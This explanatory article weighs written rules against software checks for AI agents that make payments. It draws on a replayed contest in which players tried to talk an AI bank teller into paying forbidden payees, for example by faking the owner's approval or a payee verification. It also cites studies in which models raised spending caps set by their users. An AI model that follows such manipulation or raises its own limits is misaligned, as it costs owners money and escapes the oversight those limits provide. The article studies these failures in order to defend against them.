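The owner of an AI agent can control payments with a written rule in the instructions that the model reads, or with a software check. The check is ordinary code between the model and the payment tool that approves or refuses each request by fixed rules. In September 2026 APort Technologies, a Toronto company that develops such a check, compared the two. It tested 14 models from eight labs, with and without the check, by replaying 4,371 attempts that human players had made to talk an AI bank teller into paying out money.

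When the rules allowed only some payees, models working from written rules paid a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 tests. With the software check in place, this never happened in 69,297 tests. That result follows almost automatically from how the check works, while the failure rate with written rules depends heavily on who the attackers were and what they were trying to do.

### One request under each arrangement

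Suppose the company that wanted shelves lets its agent pay three suppliers, up to $2,500 at a time. A fourth supplier writes to the agent, asks for $900, and falsely states that the owner has approved it. With only a written rule, the payment could go like this:

1. The model receives the owner's rule and the supplier's message together, as text.
2. It accepts the story about the owner's approval and writes a payment call naming the fourth supplier and $900.
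3. The payment software finds that the call is filled in properly, attaches the company's credential and sends the money.

Nothing after the second step compares the payee with the owner's list. The rule protects the company only if the model applies it.

With a software check, the first two steps can be identical, but the call then goes to the check instead of the payment tool. APort's check follows the Open Agent Passport, a specification that the company's founder, Uchibeke (2026), sets out in *Before the Tool Call*. The "passport" is a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. The check goes through it in a fixed order:

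1. Is the passport active?
2. Does it list payments among the things this agent may do?
3. Is there a set of rules for payments, and has the passport's holder passed the level of identity checking that those rules require?
4. Does the request break any of the rules, such as the maximum amount or the list of payees?

The fourth supplier is not on the list, so the check refuses the call, signs a record of the decision and returns the reason to the model. It would also refuse if the passport or the rules were missing. In Uchibeke's measurements, the median decision took 53 milliseconds.

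The supplier's story makes no difference to the check, which receives only the payee, the amount and the other fields in the call. For the same reason, the check can't control what the agent writes next. The agent could still email the supplier that $900 is on its way, which would be a false payment statement, and the check would have no record of the email.

### A contest with a level nobody could win

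The attempts came from a public contest that ran from 6 to 11 March 2026. Players chatted with five AI tellers at a simulated bank and competed for a $6,500 prize pool. According to the listing on CTFtime (2026), a site for hacking contests, the first teller could pay anyone up to $50,000 and the second could pay three approved payees up to $2,500. The third could pay one payee up to $500, and the fourth could pay one payee but required an audit code. The fifth could not pay anyone.

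Level 5 carried $5,000 of the prize money, but Uchibeke later wrote in *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions* that it was "unwinnable by design" unless a player found a flaw in the check itself. Some players worked this out and complained on CTFtime that the organisers had invited them to attack a locked system for free. One had tried various technical ways around the check and got the same refusal every time, which is some evidence that the check was sound. Another said that the middle levels had been impossible until the organisers added information days into the contest. Uchibeke replied that they had only added hints.

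The contest could not compare a written rule with a software check, because all five tellers had the check. Uchibeke still contrasts attackers' 74.6% success rate at Level 1 with 0% at Level 5. These figures mostly reflect what each teller was allowed to do, because paying a stranger at Level 1 broke no rule about payees, while every payment at Level 5 was forbidden.

The September replay is a much better test because it ran the same attempts at the same level in both arrangements. It used the 4,371 attempts, from 1,128 sessions, in two forms (the player's last message alone and the player's whole series of messages) and completed 225,964 tests. Ordinary code counted the payments from the executed tool calls, so the main result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a transcript.

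This matters because the two AI judges that APort also used were unreliable. One missed about a third of the forbidden payments. APort had planned to have people check around 300 results against the judges, but had not done so when it published.

### Forbidden payments by level and model

The table shows the results by level. At Levels 2 to 4, a forbidden payment is any payment to a payee who was not on the list, while at Level 5 all payments are forbidden.

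| Level | Payees allowed | Tests with a payment request, model alone | Forbidden payments, model alone | Forbidden payments, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | 10.9% | None possible | None possible |
| 2 | Three | 3.0% | At least 114 of 25,901 | 0 |
| 3 | One | 0.1% | At most 1 of 15,969 | 0 |
| 4 | One, with an audit code | 79.4% | 25 of 34,972 | 0 |
| 5 | None | 25.3% | 5,362 of 22,320 | 0 |

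Rates were high at Levels 4 and 5, where the instructions allowed or called for payment. At Level 4, the instructions permitted documented payments to one address, and most of the requests were for such payments. At Level 5, the instructions told the model to call the payment tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. A model that paid was following its instructions, so the 5,362 payments don't measure how well a written prohibition works.

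At the remaining levels, 2 to 4, models with only a written rule paid a forbidden payee in 0.18% of tests. This figure understates how often they broke the rules, because it counts only payments to forbidden payees. When the check was running, it refused 187 calls at these levels, 39 of them for a bad amount, a breached limit or a missing audit code. Without the check, similar payments to an approved payee would have gone through and counted as permitted.

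Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden payee at these levels. Seven of the other nine (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max, GLM-5.3, both of the DeepSeek V4 models tested, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) failed on a single family of attempts, which made it look as though somebody had already verified the payee. That family came from eight contest sessions and produced 112 of the 140 forbidden payments.

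The check is worth having even with one of the five models that had a clean record. No attempt at these levels worked on more than five models, and most of the successful ones worked on only one or two, so a clean record may mean only that nobody in the contest found an attempt that would work on that model. The players had also been writing for the contest's own teller. At Level 1, where the instructions allowed any payee and the model had to rely on its own judgement, the share of tests with a payment request ranged from zero to 42.4% across models, and this ranking did not predict which models would fail at the later levels. GPT-6 Astra had zero at Level 1 partly because its provider's filter blocked 66 of the messages before they reached the model.

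Models made payment requests about as often with the software check as without it. In 68,970 matched tests, they made requests in 25,420 with the check and 25,362 without it.

### How much the zero proves

The 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions at these levels, and one session produced 67 of them. Tests based on the same session are not independent, so it makes more sense to count sessions. About 3% of sessions contained something that got at least one model to make a forbidden payment when there was only a written rule, and none did with the check. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its true rate at about 3/*n*. For 790 sessions this gives 0.38%, the figure APort uses.

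The results with the check are missing some of the riskiest tests. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were both vulnerable to the fake verification, which worked almost only when it was spread over a series of messages, and APort has no tests of that form for either model with the check running. In the matched tests, which avoid this problem, there were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

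The statistics also make the zero look more like a discovery than it is. The study counted payments to anyone not on the list, which are exactly the payments the check refuses, so the count had to be zero unless the software had a bug or somebody found a way round it. APort accepts this about Level 5, but it is nearly as true of Levels 2 to 4. The useful finding at those levels is that the check let the permitted payments through, in 25,370 tests, while blocking the others.

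The 0.18% is more informative, but it shouldn't be used as the risk of relying on a written rule, because other studies found far higher rates. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden calls in more than 98% of the risky test cases without being told the policy, and in 13% to 15% when it had the policy in writing. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a fall from 95.3% to 40.7%, with individual models ranging from 25% to 85%. In both studies, agents without the policy broke it in almost every case, so the tasks themselves must have led them to break it. Most players in APort's contest had less reason to aim for a forbidden payee. At Level 4, for example, they scored by finding a payment that the rules allowed.

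A replay also can't adjust to the answers it gets, whereas a live attacker who is refused can try something else. In March, players got money out of the Level 1 teller in 588 of 788 attempts, but the replayed Level 1 messages led to a payment request in only about one test in nine. Newer models may account for some of that difference. All but 99 of the attempts were made during the contest, and Uchibeke says the most inventive players were only getting started on the fourth day. A determined attacker with more time could therefore probably do better against a written rule than these results suggest.

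Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the study, and owns a business that benefits if companies decide they need the check. APort discloses this and has released the test results and the code that produces the study's tables, so an outsider can recount the payments. Recounting them doesn't remove the company's influence on the choice of levels and rules. At Level 4, for instance, the version of the check used in the study required an audit code that APort's published version does not enforce.

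### Refusing payments that should go through

APort's study doesn't show how often the check would block a legitimate payment. The check refused 187 of 25,640 calls at Levels 2 to 4, or 0.7%, but all of those calls came from attacks. To measure wrongful refusals, researchers have to give agents legitimate tasks.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, did this with a different check, their own FORGE. They gave a GPT-4o agent ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work, and in some runs planted hostile instructions in the material it read. When the only safeguard was a repeated reminder of the user's request, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs, and the agent completed 83.7% of its tasks without attacks.

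They then tried two sets of rules. The stricter set blocked any consequential action once the agent had read something from an untrusted source. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. The other set allowed or blocked an action based on whether the user had asked for it and where details such as the recipient had come from. It stopped attacks about equally well, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

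The stricter rules would be nearly useless for an agent that pays bills, because an invoice is itself a message from an outsider. A list of approved payees causes less trouble but needs constant upkeep. For example, a carpenter the company hired last week would go unpaid until somebody added the carpenter to the list.

A check can also help an agent finish its work by catching a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied agents handling airline bookings. The airline's tools would carry out any properly written request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. Adding four software checks raised the share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, got right from 29.6% to 42.0%. For GPT-5.2 the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers ran that test only once. When a check refuses a request, the agent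 can try again instead of making a mistake, such as cancelling the wrong booking, that would usually fail the task.

This is better evidence about everyday mistakes than a contest with prize money. Most owners will never face a thousand strangers trying to get money out of their agent, but all will have an agent that sometimes misapplies a rule. The checks intervened in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs and made a few tasks go worse. Reddy and colleagues did not try stating the same rules more forcefully in the instructions, so some of the improvement might have been possible without new software.

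### Badly written rules

Reddy and colleagues reviewed everything their checks had blocked. The rule on which bookings a customer could cancel was right all 161 times it blocked something. The rule on baggage allowances was wrong 40 times out of 42. Both rules were short pieces of code that always gave the same answer for the same input, so the baggage rule kept repeating its mistake.

A language model may sometimes act as the owner intended even when an instruction is badly worded, but code applies a payment rule exactly as written. The rule therefore needs testing on real past payments before it goes live. If the owner of the shelf company types a limit of $250 instead of $2,500, the check will refuse every timber order. If the owner types $25,000, it will approve payments far larger than the company intended, and the signed records will show them all as correct. The second error is worse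 because nobody will complain until the money has been paid.

Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the rules express what the user wants. The guarantee also doesn't cover actions that avoid the monitored tools. If a company puts a check on its payment tool but also gives the agent a web browser in which it can type the card number, the agent can still make payments through the browser without being checked.

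### Payments that satisfy every rule

At Level 4 with the check running, 24,814 tests ended in a payment to the one approved address, each prompted by someone trying to manipulate the teller. The records show where the money went but not whether anyone owed it, and APort did not try to judge that.

The shelf company could have the same problem with a supplier on its list. Suppose the supplier bills $2,400 for timber that it never delivered. The payee is approved and the amount is under the limit, so the check allows the payment. If the supplier sends ten such bills, all ten payments go through. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness in the first version of the specification, which judges each call separately, and says that rules tracking an agent's running total are planned for the next version.

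A software check can also miss honest mistakes. If an agent is told to buy oak but orders pine from the usual supplier, neither a list of approved payees nor a spending limit would block the payment.

Some rules need information that the check doesn't have. The owner in the earlier example wanted to pay only on completion. Code can enforce that if it can look up whether the job is finished, but somebody has to enter the answer. If the agent enters it, perhaps because the carpenter emailed that the shelves were up, the protection depends on the model's judgement again. The owner would need to confirm the work, or the check would need a source that neither the agent nor the carpenter could alter.

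Other rules, such as "Don't pay for anything unreasonable", are too vague for code. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule that exists only in the model's instructions a "Pretty Please" request. It recommends fixed checks wherever the rule is concrete enough, and accepts less certain methods for the rest. A fixed check could enforce "Pay only these three suppliers", but for a vaguer rule an owner might use a second AI model to review each payment. In *AgentPolicyForge*, a reviewer model trained for the job still let through about 8% of the forbidden calls, compared with 13% to 15% for an agent policing itself. That is still much less reliable than a fixed list of payees.

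It makes sense to use both a written rule and a software check. The agent learns what the owner wants by reading the rule, so it doesn't waste time on payments the check will block or promise a supplier money it can't send. The check enforces the parts of the rule that can be written in code.

### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

All of this assumes that the owner's limits stay unchanged. In tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models raised a spending cap that a user had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that models often raised the cap when it blocked their task, even with no attacker involved.

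An agent that can change its own limits is in effect bound only by a written rule, because even a check that works perfectly will enforce whatever limit the model sets. Palumbo and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee for the same reason, and the theft from Grok's wallet began when an outsider reportedly expanded the wallet's powers.

The signature on APort's passport helps because the check verifies it on every call and would reject a copy the agent had altered. It would not help if the agent could log in to the owner's account and request a new passport with higher limits, since that signature would be genuine. The agent could also get around the check if it could change the list of payees, the records the check consults, or the software that sends each call to the check. The agent can reasonably ask for a higher limit or a new supplier, but a person should make the change,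 using a login the agent cannot use or reset.

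## Spending limits, approvals and signed mandates

An owner who has prevented an agent from changing its spending limits still has to choose those limits. Each of the usual controls stops some payments and lets others through.

| Control | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| No payment credential | Every payment by the agent itself | Promises, and payments by a person who believes the agent |
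| Prepaid balance | Losses above the money loaded | Any misuse of that money |
| Single-use card number | A second charge to the same number | A first charge that is wrong |
| Cap per payment | One very large mistake | A series of smaller payments |
| Cap per day | A large loss in one day | The same loss spread over several days |
| Approved payees | Payments to strangers | False or duplicate bills from an approved supplier |
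| Human approval above a threshold | Large payments that a careful reviewer would refuse | Payments under the threshold, and any request the reviewer doesn't read |
| Expiry | Payments after the permission's end date | Misuse before that date |
| Revocation | Payments after the owner notices a problem | Payments already made |

To revoke an agent's ability to pay, the owner should cancel its card, token or wallet permission. Telling the agent to stop paying only adds another written instruction, which it may not follow.

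A single-use card suits a purchase that the owner has already agreed to. If the shelf company had approved the carpenter's $500 advance, it could have issued a card number that worked once, for up to $500. The number would have been useless to anyone who copied it afterwards. The card would not have helped if the carpenter had taken the money and never turned up.

### A £1,426.20 bill under two caps

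The agent that negotiated the Manchester catering had no card. Suppose a similar agent has a card capped at £200 per payment and £500 per day, and tries to pay the same £1,426.20 bill. The bank refuses the whole payment because it is over £200.

The agent may then try instalments, perhaps because the caterer suggests it. If the payments are equal, it needs eight of about £178.28 each to stay under the £200 cap. The bank refuses a third payment on the same day because it would bring the day's total to £534.84, which is over the daily cap. At two payments a day, the caterer has the full sum on the fourth day. An agent that took account of both caps could pay £200, £200 and £100 each day and finish on the third.

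The caps delayed the payment but did not prevent it, and the delay helps only if somebody checks the account during those days. The refusal of the original £1,426.20 payment is an early warning, so the owner should hear about refused payments immediately.

The most that the owner can lose follows from two facts. On any calendar day, the agent can pay out no more than the daily cap, *D*. Over *n* calendar days, it can therefore pay out no more than *D* × *n*. It also can't pay out more than the balance, *B*. Both limits hold at once, so the smaller one applies:

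loss ≤ min(*B*, *D* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of calendar days from the first bad payment to the day somebody notices and stops the agent, counting both days. Suppose the account holds £3,000 and the daily cap is £500. If the bad payments start on Friday and the owner notices and stops the agent on Monday, *n* is 4 and the loss is at most £2,000. If nobody notices until the seventh day, the cap would allow £3,500, but the loss can't exceed the £3,000 in the account.

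The bound counts calendar days because many daily caps reset at midnight. Under a £500 daily cap, an agent could spend £500 at 11:50 p.m. and another £500 at 12:05 a.m. A cap on any 24-hour period would prevent this.

The formula leaves out the cap per payment because an agent can split a large sum into smaller payments. The cap still limits the damage from a single mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point.

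An owner can often reduce *n* more easily than *D*, since a lower daily cap also blocks legitimate purchases. Someone who checks the account every morning will catch a bad payment by the next calendar day. That limits the loss to £1,000 without changing either cap.

The bound fails if the agent has another way to pay. A second card with its own £500 cap doubles the daily limit. If the account refills automatically when it runs low, *B* has to include every refill.

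### Promises that no cap can stop

With both caps in place, the agent can still email the caterer to confirm the order and promise to pay £1,426.20 on the night. The bank receives no request, so neither cap applies. The agent could send the same promise to ten caterers and commit £14,262 in an afternoon while the account showed no spending. A prepaid balance or a list of approved payees would fail for the same reason.

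To limit promises, the owner has to control orders and contracts. The agent could ask for quotes freely but place orders only through a separate tool. After a person approved an order, that tool would issue a purchase order number and immediately subtract the amount from the budget. With a £500 budget for the event, the catering order would fail at this point, before the caterer bought anything.

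An agent that can write ordinary email can bypass the ordering tool by telling a supplier that the order is confirmed. The email software, not the model, should add a notice to every message, because the model could leave it out. The notice could explain that the assistant can ask for prices, but an order counts only with a purchase order number, which a named person will confirm by phone.

A notice works only if the supplier reads it, and people often skip standard text at the bottom of an email. A small caterer may also be reluctant to question a booking it wants. But the notice would give the caterer a quick way to check the booking before it bought food or turned down other work.

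### When to ask a person

Asking a person to approve every payment would catch many errors, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes the goal as expanding the set of actions that owners can safely delegate, rather than giving agents as much freedom as possible. A common compromise is to let small, routine payments through and send the others to a person.

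Davidovic and Tourpe see the main risk as letting AI systems make irreversible payments without proper controls. This suggests considering both the amount and how easily the owner could get the money back. A £150 crypto transfer may deserve a closer look than a £300 card payment.

The threshold should also apply to the running total for each payee. If a £200 threshold applied only to single payments, all eight catering instalments would go through without anybody seeing them. If the software adds up what the agent has paid the caterer that week, the second instalment brings the total to £356.56 and has to wait for approval.

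There seems to be no direct evidence of how carefully people review payment requests from agents. The closest is a survey in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), in which 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Many people apparently want to keep the final decision, but the survey doesn't show whether they would still read requests closely after reviewing many of them.

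A company could cheaply test how well its staff check payment requests by adding a few with the wrong payee or amount to a normal month's approvals and counting how many they let through. Until somebody publishes such figures, it is safer to send staff only the important requests.

Software can help choose which ones. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested a system that approves a payment, rejects it or sends it for review. The system considers the customer's past behaviour as well as the agent's identity, spending limit and permitted scope. It detected every payment outside the permitted scope, but only 72.27% of those from compromised agents. Detecting out-of-scope payments is nearly automatic, as it was for APort's check, but a compromised agent that stays within its limits is harder to recognise. The transactions and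 attacks were simulated, so these rates may not hold for real payments.

### How AP2 turns permission into a signed record

An approval is more useful if other companies can check it. The signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) are meant to make this possible. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current AP2 specification, defines a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. Each can be "open", setting limits for a future purchase, or "closed", applying to one particular purchase.

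AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent may buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one named shop for up to $200. The permission lasts an hour. If the user is away when the agent finds the sneakers, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate containing the limits.
2. A "trusted surface" displays the limits to the user. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's key. The mandates also identify the agent's own key, so that another agent can't use them.
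3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs a checkout, which lists the sneakers and their price, $199.
4. The agent writes and signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's signed checkout, which ties them to that cart.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures and compares the payee and the amount with the user's limits. If everything matches, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
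6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the fingerprint matches its current cart and that the user allowed these goods, and then starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. It returns a signed payment receipt, and the shop returns a signed checkout receipt.

If the user is present, they see the finished cart on the trusted surface and sign the closed mandates directly, with no open mandates. A shop can also switch to this process partway through, for instance if the user's request was too vague to identify a specific product.

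AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treat every agent as a potential attacker. All checks must run in ordinary code, even if the shop has its own AI agent. A misleading web page might persuade the agent to choose a worse pair of shoes from the user's list, but it couldn't raise the price above $200 or redirect the money to another shop.

This protection depends on the user noticing a bad limit in step 2. An attack that made the agent draft a mandate for $2,000 would succeed if the user approved it without reading it.

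Mandates could also protect suppliers from unfunded commitments. Under AP2, a shop must receive a valid checkout mandate before it completes a sale. A caterer following this rule would have found that the agent had no permission to order, however convincing its emails were.

The specification leaves some weak points:

- **The user's signature.** The company that provides the agent may sign on the user's behalf with its own key. It must keep that key away from the agent. One company can also fill several of the roles, or even all of them, in which case it is checking its own work.
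- **Repeat purchases.** The agent's software must not use one open mandate for several overlapping purchases. The wallet, card network and payment processor may reject such purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.
- **Revocation.** The agent should give users a way to manage active mandates, but AP2 leaves out how they could do this through a separate trusted surface. A user who no longer trusted the agent might have to cancel the card or wait for the mandate to expire.

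Some ordinary limits are also awkward to write. AP2 lets the user set a maximum for each payment, a total budget, and how often the agent may pay, so "up to £200, once a day" is easy. A cap of £500 a day across several payments is harder, because the budget covers the whole life of the mandate. The user could sign a new £500 mandate each day, or the companies involved could define a new kind of limit, but any company that didn't recognise it would have to refuse the payment.

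The units are also easy to confuse. The documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, but it gives no unit for the budget and uses 1000.00 as an example, apparently meaning dollars. A developer who entered every amount in pence could set a budget of £50,000 when they meant £500.

### Card schemes and stablecoin wallets

Visa's scheme mainly verifies which agent is making a request, rather than what its owner has permitted. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, an approved agent signs its messages, and the merchant checks the signature with a public key. This helps the merchant distinguish the agent from a malicious bot.

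Mastercard's Agent Pay lets an agent pay with a token in place of the card number, within limits the customer has set. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, to work alongside AP2. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* dates Verifiable Intent to 5 March 2026. The system is supposed to establish whether the customer authorised a purchase, whether the agent followed instructions, and whether anyone can prove it. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, it confirms the customer's approval of the cart if the customer is present, and otherwise gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation.

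Agents can also pay with stablecoins, which are crypto tokens such as USDT and USDC. A standard called x402 builds these payments into ordinary web requests. The agent asks for something, such as a page of market data, and the web service replies with a price, the token to pay in and the address to pay. The agent attaches a payment, or proof of one, to its next request.

No bank approves a crypto payment, so the wallet or the token has to enforce any limits. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of crypto payments between agents, describes two ways to do this. The owner can grant the agent an allowance, which caps how much of the owner's tokens it may transfer. Or the owner can use a programmable wallet, which checks each payment against rules, such as a cumulative limit, before allowing it. Both methods work outside the language model, as a software check does.

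Zhang and colleagues also point out that these limits don't stop an agent from misusing a valid permission or ensure that payment is tied to delivery of the service. An agent with a $50 allowance could make fifty $1 payments for worthless data without exceeding its limit. The owner would have no card issuer to ask for a refund.

The survey describes card networks as poorly suited to frequent small payments, because each payment needs a separate approval. That is a drawback for an agent buying thousands of pages at a fraction of a cent each. But each approval also lets the bank apply a cap or decline a cancelled card. That protection is valuable for a catering bill, where the delay is negligible.

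The two approaches can work together. AP2 applies to any payment method, and its sample code includes a purchase made through x402.

### Adoption and standards in late 2026

In April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe described the use of AI agents in payments as early and limited, but it has grown since. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July, and that 10 million people in the US downloaded Meta's Muse agent in 40 days. Shopping was the most common use of Muse, and purchases averaged over $200, so a cap of $200 per payment would block some ordinary purchases.

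None of these figures show how many purchases involved a signed mandate. AP2 is an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for shopping through agents. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* states that AP2 becomes active only if both the business and the agent's platform support it. According to AP2's documentation, mandates are expected to become critical in the near future, when more people delegate purchases to agents.

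The standards are still changing. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. A group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing them further. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who or what was behind an agent's transaction.

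EMVCo is a technical body owned by the card networks American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. On 1 September, it published a draft framework for a shared record of what a customer has authorised, which companies could check before, during and after a payment (EMVCo, 2026). The record could track how much an agent has spent across several shops. If a customer lets an agent spend $300 across three shops, each shop knows only about its own sale and cannot otherwise tell how much of the $300 is left.

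The draft imposes no new requirements on subscription merchants, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. The public comment period ended on 30 September. EMVCo acknowledges that so many standards could fragment the market.

Other companies are trying to connect the existing standards or adding new ones. In September, McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported on an effort to connect them. A month later, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) described a new standard that a group including Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart is developing. A small caterer is unlikely to benefit from any of these standards until its booking or payment software supports one.

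### Connecting a charge to the user's task

In August 2026, Luitel objected that purchase records may not connect the charge to the user's task, as when an agent ordered a shirt against instructions.

Luitel proposes giving each task a unique label, called a task reference, that would accompany every request and appear in every participating company's records. The label would contain no name or account number and would give the agent no authority. The AI company would sign a record linking the label to the user's account, the agent and the limits on the task.

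For the shirt, the limits might be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and not pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. The AI company would also keep the user's original words, so that an investigator could check whether it had translated them into limits correctly. At checkout, the retailer would compare the purchase with the limits and refuse it, even if the agent had a valid login. The user would get a receipt showing that the agent had tried to buy something without permission.

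AP2 already does part of this. The payment mandate contains a fingerprint of the shop's checkout, which links the charge to a particular cart, and the open mandates link that cart to the limits the user approved. Luitel's objection is therefore strongest for purchases made without AP2, where a standing login is enough to buy something. A shop that required a mandate would have refused the shirt order, because the user never signed one.

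But AP2 doesn't preserve the user's original request, so it can't show whether the agent misunderstood it before drafting the mandate. It also doesn't specify how long companies must keep their records or how to retrieve them in a dispute. AP2 doesn't currently cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, whereas Luitel wants the task reference and the original limits to carry over.

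Under the proposal, companies could use even a random label to follow a person's activity from one service to another, so Luitel wants the label to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved. Companies would still have to keep the records long enough for a customer to dispute a charge weeks later. Retailers would also have to build the check and turn away sales, which they may not do voluntarily.

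US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would generally require agents acting for a user to keep real-time records of their actions, but Luitel notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies.

### Escrow and compensation when an agent fails

Most of these controls are meant to prevent bad payments. On 8 April 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind, Virtuals Protocol and the startup T54 Labs proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a way to compensate users when prevention fails (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*).

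The standard treats jobs differently depending on whether the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result. If the job is to write a report, for example, the user mainly risks the fee. A neutral party holds the fee in escrow and releases it to the agent's provider only after someone has verified the work.

A currency trade is riskier because the agent needs the user's money before it can make the trade. In Lichtenberg's example, a user asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent loses it all on an unauthorised bet. Under the standard, the provider would have to post collateral before it could use the user's money. An underwriter could also charge a premium and promise to reimburse the user if the agent failed.

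Lichtenberg reports no test results. The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the main bottleneck. The premium would depend on how often the agent fails. If an agent lost the full $10,000 in one job out of 500, the underwriter would need to charge more than $20 per job to make a profit. If it happened in one job out of 50, the premium would have to exceed $200, which is a lot to pay for changing $10,000. A faulty model update might also cause failures for thousands of customers on the same day.

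The underwriter would also have to decide whether the agent failed or the user gave a vague instruction and disliked the result. A signed mandate would help because it shows the limits the user approved.

The standard is designed to protect the agent's user and would not help a supplier who had received a false promise. But escrow could protect suppliers too if the agent's principal paid into it. Before buying any food, the Manchester caterer could have asked the organisers to place £1,426.20 in escrow, and would have known not to start if they refused.

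## Who bears the loss

Where no escrow or insurance covers an agent's mistake, payment law and contract law determine who bears the loss. Payment law applies once money has moved, and the outcome depends mostly on whether the account holder authorised the payment. Contract law and the law of misrepresentation apply when an agent has promised or reported a payment that was never made.

The agent can't bear the loss itself. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law that AI systems have no legal personhood in the US. They cannot own property or owe damages, so a court has to find a user, developer, platform or other legal person to hold responsible.

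### One shirt under four sets of rules

In Luitel's example, the user told the agent to find a shirt but not to buy it. Suppose the shirt costs $29 and the agent pays with a card or account the user gave it earlier. The table shows the likely result under different payment rules.

| How the agent paid | Does the payment count as authorised? | Who is out of pocket first? | Who might repay them? |
|---|---|---|---|
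| US debit card | Probably | The user | The shop, if it accepts returns, or the agent's provider |
| US credit card | Probably, but the user can still dispute goods they did not accept | The card issuer, then the shop | The agent's provider, if the shop has a contract with it |
| Transfer from a US business account | It binds the business if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | The business | The shop or the agent's provider |
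| UK debit card | Unsettled | The bank if the payment was unauthorised, otherwise the user | The shop, if the user cancels within 14 days |

Few people will sue over $29, so whoever the rules leave out of pocket first will often stay that way.

### Debit cards and Regulation E

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers well against theft from their accounts by debit card or other electronic transfer. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50. A customer who reports later owes at most $500, if the report comes within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorized transfer. After those 60 days, the customer can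 owe the full amount of any further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. If no card was lost or stolen, a customer who reports within the 60 days owes nothing. The bank cannot raise these limits even if the customer was careless, for example by writing the PIN on the card.

This protection applies only if the transfer was unauthorised. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published with official commentary by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), excludes from that category transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. The exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Until then, according to the commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" even if the person, such as a family member or co-worker, goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

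If the exception covers AI agents, the user owes the whole $29. Saying "do not buy it" doesn't help, because the user told the agent and not the bank. If the agent had bought 100 shirts, the user would owe $2,900. A customer whose card was stolen with the PIN written on it would have more protection than one who gave a shopping agent careful instructions.

Users can weaken their own claim by arguing that the exception applies only to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and so does not cover an AI agent. A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is just the user's software, the user arguably initiated the payment. If the company running the agent initiated it, the exception could apply, because the company is an organisation and the user gave it the card. A user whose card was stored with the shop,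 and who gave the agent only a login there, has a better argument that they never gave anyone access to their bank account.

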